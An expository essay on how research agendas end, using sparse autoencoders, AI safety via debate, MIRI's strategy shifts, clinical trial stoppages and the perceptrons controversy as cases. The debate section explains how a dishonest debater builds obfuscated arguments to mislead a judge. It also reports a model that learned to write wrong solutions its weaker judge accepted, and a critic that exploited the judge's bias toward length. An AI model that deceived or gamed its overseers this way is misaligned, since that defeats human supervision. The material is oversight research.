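That final test is essential because, without new data, the method would seem to discover something every time. Suppose none of an SAE's 10,000 latents is really related to clicks. About 500 of them will still pass a significance test at the 5% level by chance. If researchers test those 500 on new headlines, about 25 will pass again, and a stricter threshold will remove most of those.

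### A finding or a retreat?

There are good reasons to be suspicious of the distinction. Peng and colleagues drew it after the results were in, and it puts every SAE failure in the same category. They have also softened their recommendation. In June 2025 the paper's title told readers to use SAEs to discover unknown concepts, "not to act on known concepts". The version published in 2026 drops those words, and Peng and colleagues now say that SAEs may prove useful for known concepts too, citing newer results on steering and unlearning. This is a fair response to new evidence, but it means a future success on a known concept would no longer count against their position.

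The ability to find patterns without labels was part of the appeal of SAEs from the start, so discovery wasn't a goal invented later to rescue them. Smith and colleagues had found unexpected flaws in their own data this way before they announced their decision. The change in goal is a loss, at least for now, only for researchers who wanted canonical features, since the others already wanted a tool for exploration.

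SAEs could also fail at the new goal. Someone could show that a good language model produces better hypotheses when asked to read the same headlines, and this baseline gets harder to beat as language models improve. SAEs have faced fewer comparisons of this kind than they have on probing. The evidence from headlines comes from a study by the same group that makes the recommendation. In another of the group's examples, Claude was found to choose the rhyme "rabbit" before writing the line that ends with it. That work used transcoders and a follow-up intervention, and nobody had tried a rival method on the same problem. In the exercise where teams searched for a model's hidden goal, searching the training data was already a good alternative.

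Discovery is also harder to evaluate. Researchers can count how many of an SAE's suggestions hold up, but not how many important concepts it missed. Two SAEs trained on the same data may share fewer than half of their latents, so a second one could well reveal something the first missed. This hardly matters to a social scientist looking for ideas, but an SAE that turns up nothing provides little reassurance to someone who wants to know whether a model has any dangerous tendencies.

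The recommendation is therefore better described as a finding about where SAEs work than as a retreat, although there is much less evidence for it than for the failures it is meant to explain. DeepMind's team came to nearly the same view after its own experiments. By late 2026, SAEs had a similar place in the survey by Barez and colleagues, which lists them among the main tools of automated interpretability, where AI agents search models for things worth investigating, but not among the main tools of the pragmatic or ambitious approaches.

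Researchers may disagree about whether discovery is important enough to justify more work on SAEs. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some people will think the most pressing problems involve concepts we can already name, such as deception. These people could accept all of the paper's claims about where SAEs work and still choose to work on something else.

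## Telling the three apart when they occur together

By the end of 2025, researchers had refuted some claims about SAEs, Google DeepMind's team had moved effort to other projects, and the team had also adopted a new goal. Many endings are mixed like this, so it helps to ask separately about an agenda's claims, the effort behind it and its goal:

1. Which claim, if any, do researchers now believe is false, and what test convinced them?
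2. Would they resume the work if it were cheap or they had plenty of time?
3. Do they still judge success by the original goal?
4. Did their reasons come before the decision or after it?

A specific claim that failed a specific test indicates refutation. Work that people would resume under easier conditions has been deprioritized, and a new standard of success indicates reframing. The order of events helps show how much to trust the reasons people give.

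### Evidence for each answer

Experiments and proofs are the best evidence about a claim, because other people can examine what was tested or proved. Announcements are less reliable, because a team that says its approach failed may have seen a prediction go wrong or may only have run out of patience. Experiments can also mislead if an auxiliary assumption is wrong, as in Palmer's search for stomach bacteria.

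Whether work would resume under easier conditions is a hypothetical question, so the evidence is indirect. A team may have published the conditions under which it would resume the work. Its budget can show whether it was short of money, although a team can keep the same total budget while completely changing what it works on. Researchers who continue the work elsewhere probably still believe in it, but they may also continue because it is what they know how to do.

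One can find a change of goal by comparing how a team measured success before and after. Mission statements are a poor guide because an aim as broad as making AI safe can stay the same through any number of failed projects. The relevant goal is one the project could have failed to meet.

Dated documents show the order of events. If a team complained about slow progress a year before it stopped, it did not invent the complaint to excuse stopping, though it may have stopped for another reason. A reason that first appears after the decision may still be honest, because people often decide in private and explain their reasons months later.

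### AI safety via debate

The AI safety via debate agenda began with a 2018 paper by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. Its goal is to let people supervise AI systems on questions they can't judge directly. Two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge, and training rewards the winner. Researchers hope honesty is the winning strategy, because an honest debater can point to a flaw in a dishonest argument.

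*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that has written a large change to a program. Its opponent says that one function returns the wrong value. The two trace the function step by step until they disagree only about which version of a library the program uses. The judge can check the version without understanding the rest of the program.

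The 2018 paper proved that a judge with limited time can reach the right answer in this way for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Nobody expected to have these, but researchers hoped that an AI's own concepts would give it shortcuts through arguments far too long for a person to read.

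### The obfuscated arguments problem

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) describe what happened when people played the debaters and argued about physics problems before judges who found such problems hard. The dishonest debaters used many tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop most of them. For example, some debaters made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them, so the new rules let the opponent question a copy of the debater that had not seen the later exchanges. With human debaters, a teammate stood in for the copy.

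The researchers had no remedy for obfuscated arguments, which a dishonest debater builds as follows:

1. Start with a false answer. Choose a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong.
2. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer. At least one of these two statements must be false, but the debater need not know which.
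3. Defend each statement in the same way, with a new subclaim, and keep going.

The result is a large argument with a fatal flaw that neither debater can find. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong, but can say only that each step has a small chance of being mistaken. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct. In either case, almost every step the judge checks is sound.

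In Barnes and Christiano's formal logic version, exactly one of the final statements is false. The number of statements doubles each round, so after ten rounds there are 1,024. A judge who checks 100 at random has less than a 10% chance of finding the false one.

Barnes and Christiano also give an example with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. Quick tests show that it is not prime. A dishonest debater who wants to deny this picks a suitable number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. To know which claim is false, the honest debater would have to know something about the factors, which is hard to find out. Barnes and Christiano did not expect this argument to fool anyone, since a judge could learn to distrust it. They worried more about the physics arguments, which looked like honest ones.

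### A protocol or an agenda?

Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate could verify anything for which a human-understandable argument exists, however long, but they now called this hope "overly optimistic". They concluded that if the debaters have limited computing power, people can trust only conclusions that the debaters could have verified with their own resources. In complexity theory terms, the class of problems that debate can settle shrinks from PSPACE to MA, roughly the problems with proofs short enough to write out and check. The 2018 theorem is still correct, but its assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power turned out to matter a great deal.

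The evidence was good but not conclusive. The researchers could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and they could find no rule that excluded these without also excluding honest arguments. But they had not systematically shown the arguments to other experts, who might have spotted the flaws.

They therefore refuted an ambitious claim about the protocols available at the time. They did not show that every possible protocol would fail, or that debate is useless for shorter arguments or arguments that can survive a few mistakes.

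The other questions also have fairly clear answers. The goal was still to learn whatever a model knows. Barnes and Christiano had been thinking about other ways to reach it, such as finding reasons to trust what models learn from data. They thought machine learning experiments or theory would probably help more with this than further experiments with people. This change of priorities followed from the result they had just published. Other researchers continued with debate. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman calls debate between AIs with a human moderator his group's main agenda in this area and describes it as a "fork" of the older ideas.

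### The repair

Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced prover-estimator debate, in which a prover defends an answer and an estimator assigns probabilities. The honest debater now only has to express reasonable uncertainty about where the flaw in an obfuscated argument might be, instead of having to find it.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives his own probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice breaks the question into subclaims, and Bob gives a probability for each.
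3. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 on that subclaim until they reach one that the human can judge.

Alice gains points if she is right about the direction of Bob's error and loses points if she is wrong. The protocol compares each of Bob's estimates with what he says in the next round, and his last estimate with the human's judgment.

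Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a probability of 0.9. If Alice picks one and says that 0.9 is too low, she gains 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 in the tenth. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so she gets nothing for the obfuscation.

The same arithmetic can hurt an honest Alice. Suppose all ten subclaims are true and her conclusion needs every one of them. A dishonest Bob can give each a probability of 0.9 and insist that exactly one is false, which would make the conclusion false. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but only 0.1 wrong about each subclaim, so Alice earns little by correcting him.

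For this reason, Alice's argument has to be stable, meaning that small errors about the subclaims can't change the conclusion much. If Bob's probabilities are each wrong by at most ε, the probability of the conclusion can be wrong by at most ρ × ε. In the example with ten subclaims, ρ is 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast such delicate arguments with the claim that most studies find a certain drug effective, when two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that claim, so ρ is only 4.

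The protocol also assumes that an honest Alice can answer all her own subclaims. The number of subclaims at each step must be small, because the computation Bob needs grows exponentially with it. The protocol's guarantee holds on average over many questions. If Alice has only an unstable argument, she loses even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, but requiring stable arguments excludes much of mathematics, where one wrong step can ruin a proof. They suggest that debaters could submit mathematical subclaims to a proof checker instead.

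An early version of the paper's repair defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem false. Three of the researchers found the error, and the corrected version of July 2026 fixes it by using the overall probability of each subclaim. The original theorem was refuted in the strictest sense, but this barely affected the agenda because a similar theorem was true.

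### Debate in 2026

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) has since proposed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice again breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob can either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or choose a subclaim to pursue. The guarantee now holds for each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does.

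If ρ is 4 and the debate has three levels, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie each time they run it. The chance that he misses it in all 300 of 300 runs is less than 1%. With 99 subclaims at every step, checking everything would mean examining 970,299 small claims.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box, using the judge's answers without assuming anything about how they fit together. Barnes and Christiano had reported only that they had not found a way to verify long, delicate arguments. Because the new proof covers all black-box protocols, progress on such arguments will need a different assumption about the judge.

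Experiments have become more encouraging. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on math problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without debate, the trained model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With an opponent criticizing each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

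This worked only because the researchers limited the length of the critiques. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge was biased toward long answers. The main experiment also used only one critique of each solution, so it provides little evidence about whether debaters can take apart a very long argument. It is also unclear how well an AI judge stands in for a person. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a difference between the two in its title.

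*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) proposes changing what the theory is about. It argues that an AI's advantage over people probably comes less from computation than from having learned facts they don't know, so learning should be central. Barnes and Christiano had already distinguished knowledge that comes from step-by-step reasoning, which debate can check, from knowledge that comes from finding patterns in data. The proposal reframes the theory but keeps the purpose of supervising AI systems.

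Applying the procedure to debate as a whole therefore gives one refuted claim, a partial repair and some shifts in method, and the agenda is still active.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that spent most of its history on technical research into making smarter-than-human AI safe. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, writes in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that its founders first wanted to build such AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, came to think this assumption was completely wrong, which led directly to MIRI adopting safety as its new goal around 2003.

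MIRI's later changes are harder to classify. In 2017 it began work on a set of research directions that became its largest focus. The project that most excited Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, sought new foundations for AI that people could align. It aimed to avoid gradient descent, the gradual adjustment of a network's weights that produces nearly all modern AI systems.

In December 2020, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* quoted Soares as saying that the project had "largely failed, in the sense that neither Eliezer nor I have sufficient hope" to keep focusing on it. He defined failure by two people's hopes, without mentioning a test. He was uncertain whether the cause was "implementation failures on our part", the difficulty of the subject or "flaws in the underlying theory". Only flaws in the theory would make this a refutation. Soares and many of his colleagues still had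 some hope in the theory, and some of them kept trying to rescue the work.

Outsiders could not settle the matter, because MIRI kept most of this research private by default. The secrecy may have been one of the implementation failures. Abram Demski, who worked on a different MIRI team, later wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that secret research lacks the feedback public research gets, which he thought slowed it down significantly. He added that some people at MIRI disagreed.

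Soares gave time as a separate reason, writing that AI alignment was "working under a deadline", so if work went slowly enough it was better to give up and try something else. Both this concern and the disappointment predated the decision. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reported that its researchers gave a moderately higher probability to AGI before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier, and that this affected their priorities. In December 2019 MIRI said it was disappointed with its concrete results so far.

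MIRI's goal stayed the same in 2020. Its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) said the institute was looking for approaches with better odds of solving the alignment problem. This was deprioritization, caused by slow progress and a deadline, and it left open whether the theory was sound.

### MIRI's turn to policy

In 2023 MIRI's main priority became an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, along with public communication that might bring one about. Bourgon announced this in January 2024 and gave two reasons. One was that "our hope in anyone finding technical solutions in time has declined". The other was that politicians and the public had responded to warnings about AI better than MIRI expected, for instance after Yudkowsky published an article in *TIME* in March 2023.

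The first reason combines a judgment about research with a belief about the time left before AGI. Bourgon wrote that the whole field had made little progress compared with what was needed, and that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been more impressive than some of his colleagues expected. In a poll that fall, most of MIRI's researchers expected AGI within ten years, with a median of nine. People who expected AGI in 2100 might have found the same rate of progress acceptable.

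Later summaries make these distinctions harder to see. MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research "has gone far too slowly to prevent disaster", and described the cuts that began in 2020 and the turn to policy as parts of one change of mind. But MIRI's new hope about politics dates from 2023, so it can't explain cuts that began three years earlier.

The turn can also be called a reframing of MIRI's working aim, but not of its technical agendas, which lost priority. MIRI still wanted humanity to get safely through the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, but its working aim changed from learning how to build such AI safely to stopping people from building it for now. It still judged its technical research by the old standard and expected it to fall short.

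One MIRI staff member disagreed, arguing in a footnote to Bourgon's announcement that research was the institute's greater strength in the medium to long term and should remain a substantial focus.

MIRI's total budget barely reflects how much its work changed. MIRI spent about $7.7 million in 2020, when its team was at its largest, and MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025. By then it supported only "a small amount" of technical alignment research of its own. Its 2026 plans still included $2.3 million for "Research", but this category now covers most of its governance work.

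### When the answers conflict

MIRI's other main technical program, Agent Foundations, shows how the answers can conflict. It was a mathematical and philosophical study of goal-directed minds. One problem was to determine when an AI that can rewrite itself would keep the properties that make it safe. In June 2024 the newsletter *MIRI updates* announced that the team would leave. Soares and Yudkowsky had become pessimistic about such work "yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes".

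This suggests that the work would have continued if there had been more time. A reader asked why MIRI, which was campaigning for a pause in AI development, would not support research that could use the time a pause would provide. A MIRI employee answered that its leaders did not have enough hope in Agent Foundations in particular, though the employee thought it was good that the work existed. Bourgon had also reported that Soares and Yudkowsky thought humanity should enhance its intelligence before attempting technical alignment. A few more decades might therefore not have been enough for them.

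The researchers' later work supports a different answer. Demski said that people inside and outside MIRI had advised him to continue roughly the same research, and he did. In 2026 he, Scott Garrabrant and three others formed a team at Resolution, an organization that aims to automate alignment research. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Jeremy Gillen says they will work "in the spirit of" the MIRI team and try to use AI to go faster.

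Gillen thinks the research is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and he considers slowing AI development a higher priority in general. He ranks the two in the same order as MIRI's leaders do, but still thinks someone should do the research. The revival therefore does not show that the deadline had become less pressing.

In such a case, it is best to specify whom each classification applies to. The leaders deprioritized the work because of the deadline and their doubts about this line of research. The researchers agreed with much of that assessment but continued. Nobody reported a test that refuted the program's central ideas.

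### Endings without a recorded reason

Sometimes nobody writes down why an agenda lost favor. Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) is a relative of debate in which people supervise an AI by breaking hard questions into easier ones. Barnes and Christiano thought a version of the obfuscated arguments problem affected it too. A reader of their post later asked whether this was the main reason interest in IDA seemed to have declined, but nobody answered there. The timing fits that explanation, but researchers could also have left because other methods looked more promising or because the leading advocates had changed jobs. Without interviews or internal documents, the reason for the decline should be classified as "unknown".

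Departures can end work before anyone has judged it. OpenAI's Superalignment team set out in 2023 to solve the alignment problem in four years, and the company disbanded it in 2024 after both its leaders left. According to *MIRI updates*, one of them, Jan Leike, said the team had struggled to get enough computing power and that safety had come second to products. A few months later, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half the company's AGI safety staff had left. Leike's account suggests that the team lacked resources and support, and none of this is evidence that its methods were failing. But he was explaining his own resignation, and OpenAI may have seen the matter differently.

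A funder's choice can have the same effect, and outsiders may find it harder to detect. They can largely rule it out in MIRI's case, because MIRI expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserves, enough for about two years, and did not know whether its earlier donors would support the new strategy. The large gifts reported in *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) came well after the change. Without those figures, an outsider could easily have concluded that MIRI let the Agent Foundations team go because it was short of money.

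## What goes wrong when the three are confused

Researchers who never worked on an agenda often learn only that it stopped. The papers dry up, and a newcomer who asks about it hears that people tried it and gave up. A short argument explains why this can mislead the newcomer:

1. Refutation, deprioritization and reframing justify different beliefs: that a particular claim is false, that a team had something better to do, or that its members wanted something else.
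2. Their reopening conditions differ too. A refuted claim deserves another look if someone finds a flaw in the test. Deprioritized work does if it gets cheaper, if a rival disappoints or if there turns out to be more time. After a reframing, the old work makes sense again for anyone who wants what the old goal promised.
3. Outsiders often can't tell which of these happened.
4. So people who know only that researchers abandoned an agenda will often be wrong about which of its claims are false, whether it is worth retrying, and how often such agendas fail.

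The first two premises follow almost directly from the definitions. The third is empirical, and some of the earlier cases support it. For example, MIRI kept most of its research private, and nobody seems to have written down why interest in iterated distillation and amplification declined.

An invented example shows how large the errors can be. Suppose that 100 agendas in some field have ended:

| How they ended | Number | Chance that the main claim is true |
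|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 20 | 0.05 |
| Deprioritized | 60 | 0.40 |
| Reframed | 20 | 0.50 |

A careful outsider who knows these figures, but not how any particular agenda ended, should give each main claim a probability of 0.35, which is the correct average but not the correct probability for any single agenda. If a second attempt is worthwhile whenever the probability is above 0.38, the outsider retries nothing and misses 80 good candidates. If the threshold is 0.30, the outsider retries everything, including the 20 refuted agendas. A less careful outsider who assumes that every abandoned agenda was refuted will count 100 refutations instead of 20.

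### Reasons for not recording reasons

One objection to recording people's stated reasons is that they are unreliable, since some deprioritizations are partly refutations described more politely. Such a record could be worse than none, because readers would trust it. But how unreliable the reasons are is an empirical question, and medicine has the data to answer part of it.

Another objection is that funders have to choose among the options as they are now, so two agendas with the same net value today deserve the same treatment, whatever their histories.

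Two agendas that are equally poor investments today can differ in value later. Suppose that each would be worth 100 if it succeeded. An experiment has reduced the first one's chance of success to 0.01, and the work would cost 6. The second has a 0.2 chance of success but would cost 25. Both have an expected net value of −5. If computing then becomes cheaper and both costs fall by four-fifths, the first agenda's net value rises to −0.2 and the second's to 15. A funder who recorded only that both were poor investments would not know which one to reconsider.

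The objection does hold when a funder can re-evaluate an agenda from scratch with little effort, or will never return to it. A careful record of why a two-week project ended may not be worth the time.

### Clinical trials that stopped early

ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry of medical studies, asks people who halt a trial early to explain why in their own words. Like a research agenda, a trial needs people and money to continue, though it is much smaller. It also tests a claim, usually that a drug acting on a certain target in the body will help with a certain disease.

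Razuvayevskaya, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage*, classified the reasons why 28,561 clinical trials stopped. They finetuned the language model BERT on about 4,500 hand-sorted reasons, then used it to sort the rest. The most common reason, at about 37%, was that too few patients had enrolled. Only 2,197 trials, or just under 8%, stopped because of negative results, such as signs that the drug didn't work. Another 977, about 3.4%, stopped because of safety or side effects. Most of these trials therefore gave no good evidence that the drug had failed.

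The researchers then checked whether the reasons matched independent evidence about the drugs. Most of the drugs act on the product of a known gene. A trial has genetic support if, for example, people with variants of that gene are unusually likely to have the disease. The researchers measured the connection between the reasons and genetic support with an odds ratio, which is the odds of genetic support in one group of trials divided by the odds in the others. A ratio of 1 means the odds are the same.

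For trials that stopped because of negative results, the odds ratio for genetic support was 0.61. If 20% of the other trials had genetic support, about 13% of these would have it. Trials that stopped because of the COVID-19 pandemic showed no association with genetic support. We would expect this if the stated reasons were informative, since a pandemic can close a trial of a good drug as easily as one of a bad drug.

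The odds ratio for all stopped trials together was 0.73. Someone who knew only that a trial had stopped would have to use that figure, which understates the association for trials with negative results and overstates it for trials the pandemic interrupted.

Trials were about 1.5 times as likely to stop for safety reasons if the target gene was one in which people rarely carry damaging variants, a sign that the body can't easily do without it. The risk was also about 1.3 times as high for genes that are active in many tissues. These patterns came largely from cancer trials. A drug company might therefore respond to negative results by choosing targets with better evidence of a link to the disease, and to safety problems by avoiding genes that do too many other things.

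The comparison with the pandemic is imperfect. Cancer trials made up 48% of the trials with a stated reason for stopping but rarely stopped because of COVID-19, so the pandemic group had a different mix of diseases. Its trials were also more recent, and companies may have chosen them with more attention to genetics.

### Doubts behind a neutral label

The trials with too few patients fit the argument less well. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues had expected low enrollment to be unrelated to the quality of the drug, but these trials also had weaker genetic support, as did trials that stopped for business or administrative reasons. The researchers infer that some of the teams had lost confidence in the drug, whatever reason they gave.

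Lack of patients may be the true reason a trial stopped, even if doubts about the drug caused the shortage. Doctors who doubt a drug may refer fewer patients to the trial, and a company with doubts may spend less on recruitment. Badly funded trials may also tend both to test weaker ideas and to recruit poorly, in which case the stated reason could be accurate and the connection with genetics indirect.

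The objection about unreliable reasons is therefore partly right, and a neutral explanation deserves some suspicion. But the reasons were still informative, even though human annotators sometimes disagreed about how to classify them. Pairs of annotators scored between 0.66 and 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers could discover the hidden doubts only because the registry kept low enrollment separate from other reasons. The pandemic was a useful comparison because it was an outside cause that anyone could verify. Such reasons should count for more than a team's account of its own state of mind.

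### Which trials started again

Some direct evidence also indicates that reopening depends on the reason for stopping. Huo, Ai and colleagues (2021), in *General characteristics and reasons for the discontinuation of drug clinical trials*, examined 312 discontinued trials in mainland China and found that 90 had restarted. Of the 41 that had stopped because of problems with the protocol (the plan for carrying out the trial), 28 restarted (68%), compared with 62 of the other 271 (23%). This makes sense because a team can rewrite a bad protocol.

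It is also easy to overestimate failure from the same data. Of the 312 trials, only 91 stopped because the drug seemed unsafe or ineffective, and 177 stopped before anyone had enrolled, so they could not have shown whether the drug worked. Huo and colleagues searched for restarts by drug and sponsor name, so they may have missed cases where another company took over.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

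The best-known case of confusion in AI research concerns neural networks. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built the Mark I perceptron, a machine that learned to recognize simple images. Its 400 light sensors were connected to 512 intermediate units by fixed connections, and it learned by adjusting the weights between those units and its 8 outputs.

A network with only one layer of adjustable weights has strict limits. Suppose that an output should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on, a function called exclusive-or. The output adds up the weights of the active inputs, w₁ and w₂, and turns on if the total exceeds a threshold θ. This requires:

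- 0 ≤ θ, so that it stays off when both inputs are off.
- w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ, so that either input alone turns it on.
- w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ, so that it stays off when both inputs are on.

The middle condition implies that w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2θ, which is at least θ, so the last condition is impossible. An extra unit that detects when both inputs are on solves the problem. If each input has a weight of 1, the extra unit has a weight of −2 and the output has a threshold of 0.5, then one active input gives a total of 1, and two give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

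The extra unit has to see both inputs. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Seymour Papert (1969) asked what happens when the image is large and each intermediate unit can see only a small part of it. They studied a few well-chosen cases thoroughly rather than attempt a very general theory. One case was parity, which is whether the number of active sensors is odd or even. They proved that computing parity requires at least one unit that sees the whole image.

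Another case was connectedness, or whether a figure is all in one piece. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, describes a simplified version of their proof, which resembles the argument about exclusive-or. Imagine a long figure in two pieces. Changing its left end joins the pieces, and so does changing its right end, but changing both ends separates them again. No unit is large enough to see both ends. Let s be the perceptron's total for the original figure, and let the changes to the left and right ends add a and b:

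- s ≤ θ, because the original is not connected.
- s + a > θ and s + b > θ, because either change connects it.

So a and b are both positive, and s + a + b also exceeds θ. The perceptron therefore wrongly classifies the figure with both changes as connected.

These proofs refuted the claim that a perceptron of this kind could recognize any pattern by combining local information, but they didn't cover networks with several layers of adjustable weights. Researchers already knew that such networks could compute exclusive-or, but nobody had a good way to train them. Minsky and Papert offered only a conjecture about these networks, "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and said that confirming or rejecting it was an important research problem. They also mentioned that someone might discover a powerful theorem about learning in such networks, which was close to a reopening condition.

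### How a conjecture came to look like a proof

Many people remembered Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* only as proof that neural networks were a dead end. Papert (1988) acknowledges this reading in *One AI or Many?* but says that the book demonstrated "something much less than this". He blames AI researchers' habit of judging whole kinds of machine at once instead of asking which tasks each is good for. He also admits to some hostility, and says that he and Minsky were partly motivated by the funding and effort going into what they considered misguided applications.

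Much of the work on neural networks had stopped before the book was published in 1969, so the book does not fully explain the field's decline. Two groups had already deprioritized neural networks. Olazaran interviewed several of the people involved. One group, at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), had built a neural network machine called Minos but could not train more than one of its layers. Nils Nilsson, a leading member, recalled that in about 1965 or 1966 the group decided that other AI techniques interested them more, though he still expected neural networks to be useful some day. The group then built a mobile robot named Shakey. Bernard Widrow, who led the other group, moved to signal processing, where his learning methods worked well on antennas and telephone systems.

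Rosenblatt continued his research with less and less money until he died in 1971. Accounts differ on when the money ran out. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research said that Rosenblatt had trouble getting more funding well before the book appeared. In 1971, a colleague at Cornell remembered large grants only a few years earlier and blamed the decline on a new rule that tied military research money to military needs.

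The book may still bear some responsibility despite these dates. Olazaran points out that many of its arguments were well known by the mid-1960s, and Minsky had been a consultant to the SRI group. The arguments probably encouraged people to leave, but researchers already knew that single-layer networks were limited, and their failure to train deeper ones was also a good reason to leave.

The book's greater influence may have been on how people understood the decline afterward. In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), Olazaran argues that people came to believe AI researchers had to abandon neural networks because of the rise of symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules for manipulating symbols. Supporters of symbolic AI had most of the money and the leading laboratories, and they benefited if people thought the alternative had been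 proved impossible. One can accept this and still doubt Olazaran's broader view that technical superiority never explains how a controversy ends, since nobody could train deep networks well in 1966, whoever controlled the funding.

A general slump in AI doesn't explain the decline either. According to Communications of the ACM's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, membership of the main American interest group for AI grew from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 in 1978. Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms* reports that AI textbooks no longer discussed neural networks by the 1980s, so students had little chance to learn that the question about deeper networks was still open.

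The revival came largely from outside the leading AI laboratories. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams publicized backpropagation, a way to calculate how much each weight in a network with several layers contributes to an error. Papert was not very impressed, noting that one such network had needed 2,232 repetitions of its training cycle to learn exclusive-or. But networks with many layers now underlie nearly all leading AI systems, so the conjecture that they would be sterile was badly wrong.

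It is uncertain how much harm the confusion did. Backpropagation needs a lot of data and computing power to achieve much, and both were scarce in the 1970s. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt's early work, thought that a much larger machine would have been pointless at the time. A more accurate record might have brought the revival forward by only a few years, but keeping one would have taken almost no effort.

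### Refuted findings that keep their standing

People can also make the opposite mistake and assume a claim has held up because researchers still rely on it. Psychology provides good evidence of this because teams have repeated many published experiments and reported which results they could reproduce.

In *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (2022), Paul von Hippel tracked citations of 98 psychology journal articles from 2008 that other researchers had tried to replicate by 2015. A failed replication reduced citations of the original by only 5–9% compared with a successful one, and the difference was not statistically significant. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited an original study also cited the replication attempt.

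Because a citation is not always an endorsement, Hardwicke and colleagues (2021), in *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, classified citations of four well-known findings as favorable or unfavorable. Large replications by many laboratories had strongly contradicted all four findings. After the replications, favorable citations declined slightly and unfavorable ones increased slightly. Most articles that cited the original finding did not mention the replication. Among those that mentioned it and still cited the original favorably, only about half explicitly defended the original.

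Researchers who defend a finding after a failed replication may have a good case, because a replication depends on auxiliary assumptions like any other test, and the new participants or materials may have differed in some way that mattered. But authors who never mention the replication aren't making that case, and many probably don't know about it.

Citations are a poor guide to whether a claim has been refuted. Neural networks lost much of their standing even though nobody had refuted the claim that deeper networks could learn, and some findings in psychology have kept most of their standing despite strong evidence against them.

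### What a closing statement should record

A team that ends an agenda can prevent much of this confusion with a page or two of explanation. The SRI group's decision makes a useful example. Its members' later recollections are enough to reconstruct roughly what they could have written in 1966:

| What to record | What the SRI group might have written |
|---|---|
| Claims that are now refuted | A single trainable layer can learn any classification we need |
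| Claims that remain open | Networks with several trainable layers can learn much more |
| What was tried | Several attempts to train more than one layer of Minos, without success |
| Why the work is stopping now | Funding is running out, and other AI techniques look more promising |
| Whether the goal has changed | Not much; we still want machines that can perceive |
| What would justify returning | A practical way to train several layers |

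A student who read this in 1975 would have known which problem to work on.

For a refuted claim, the statement should describe the test in enough detail for others to find a flaw in it. Palmer's report on stomach bacteria was useful to later readers only if they knew which stain he had used. For deprioritized work, the team should name the alternative it preferred and, if possible, give numbers for the conditions that would reopen the work. "If training costs fall by a factor of ten" is much easier to check than "if there is significant progress". After a reframing, the team should say how the work did by the old standard, since some readers will still care about that standard.

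Dates help outsiders judge whether the reasons came before the decision, and so does a record of any disagreement within the team, such as the footnote in which one MIRI staff member argued for keeping more research. It also helps to say what the decision does not imply, as Smith and colleagues did when they denied that SAEs were useless.

Evidence from clinical trials suggests that even honest teams may leave out doubts they have barely admitted to themselves. Some trials have a committee of independent experts who monitor the data and can recommend stopping. Eleven of the Chinese trials stopped on such a committee's advice, mainly because of serious safety concerns. A research team could similarly ask a colleague with no stake in the agenda to read its draft and say which reasons the evidence supports. This would be most useful when the stated reason is neutral, such as a lack of staff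 or time.

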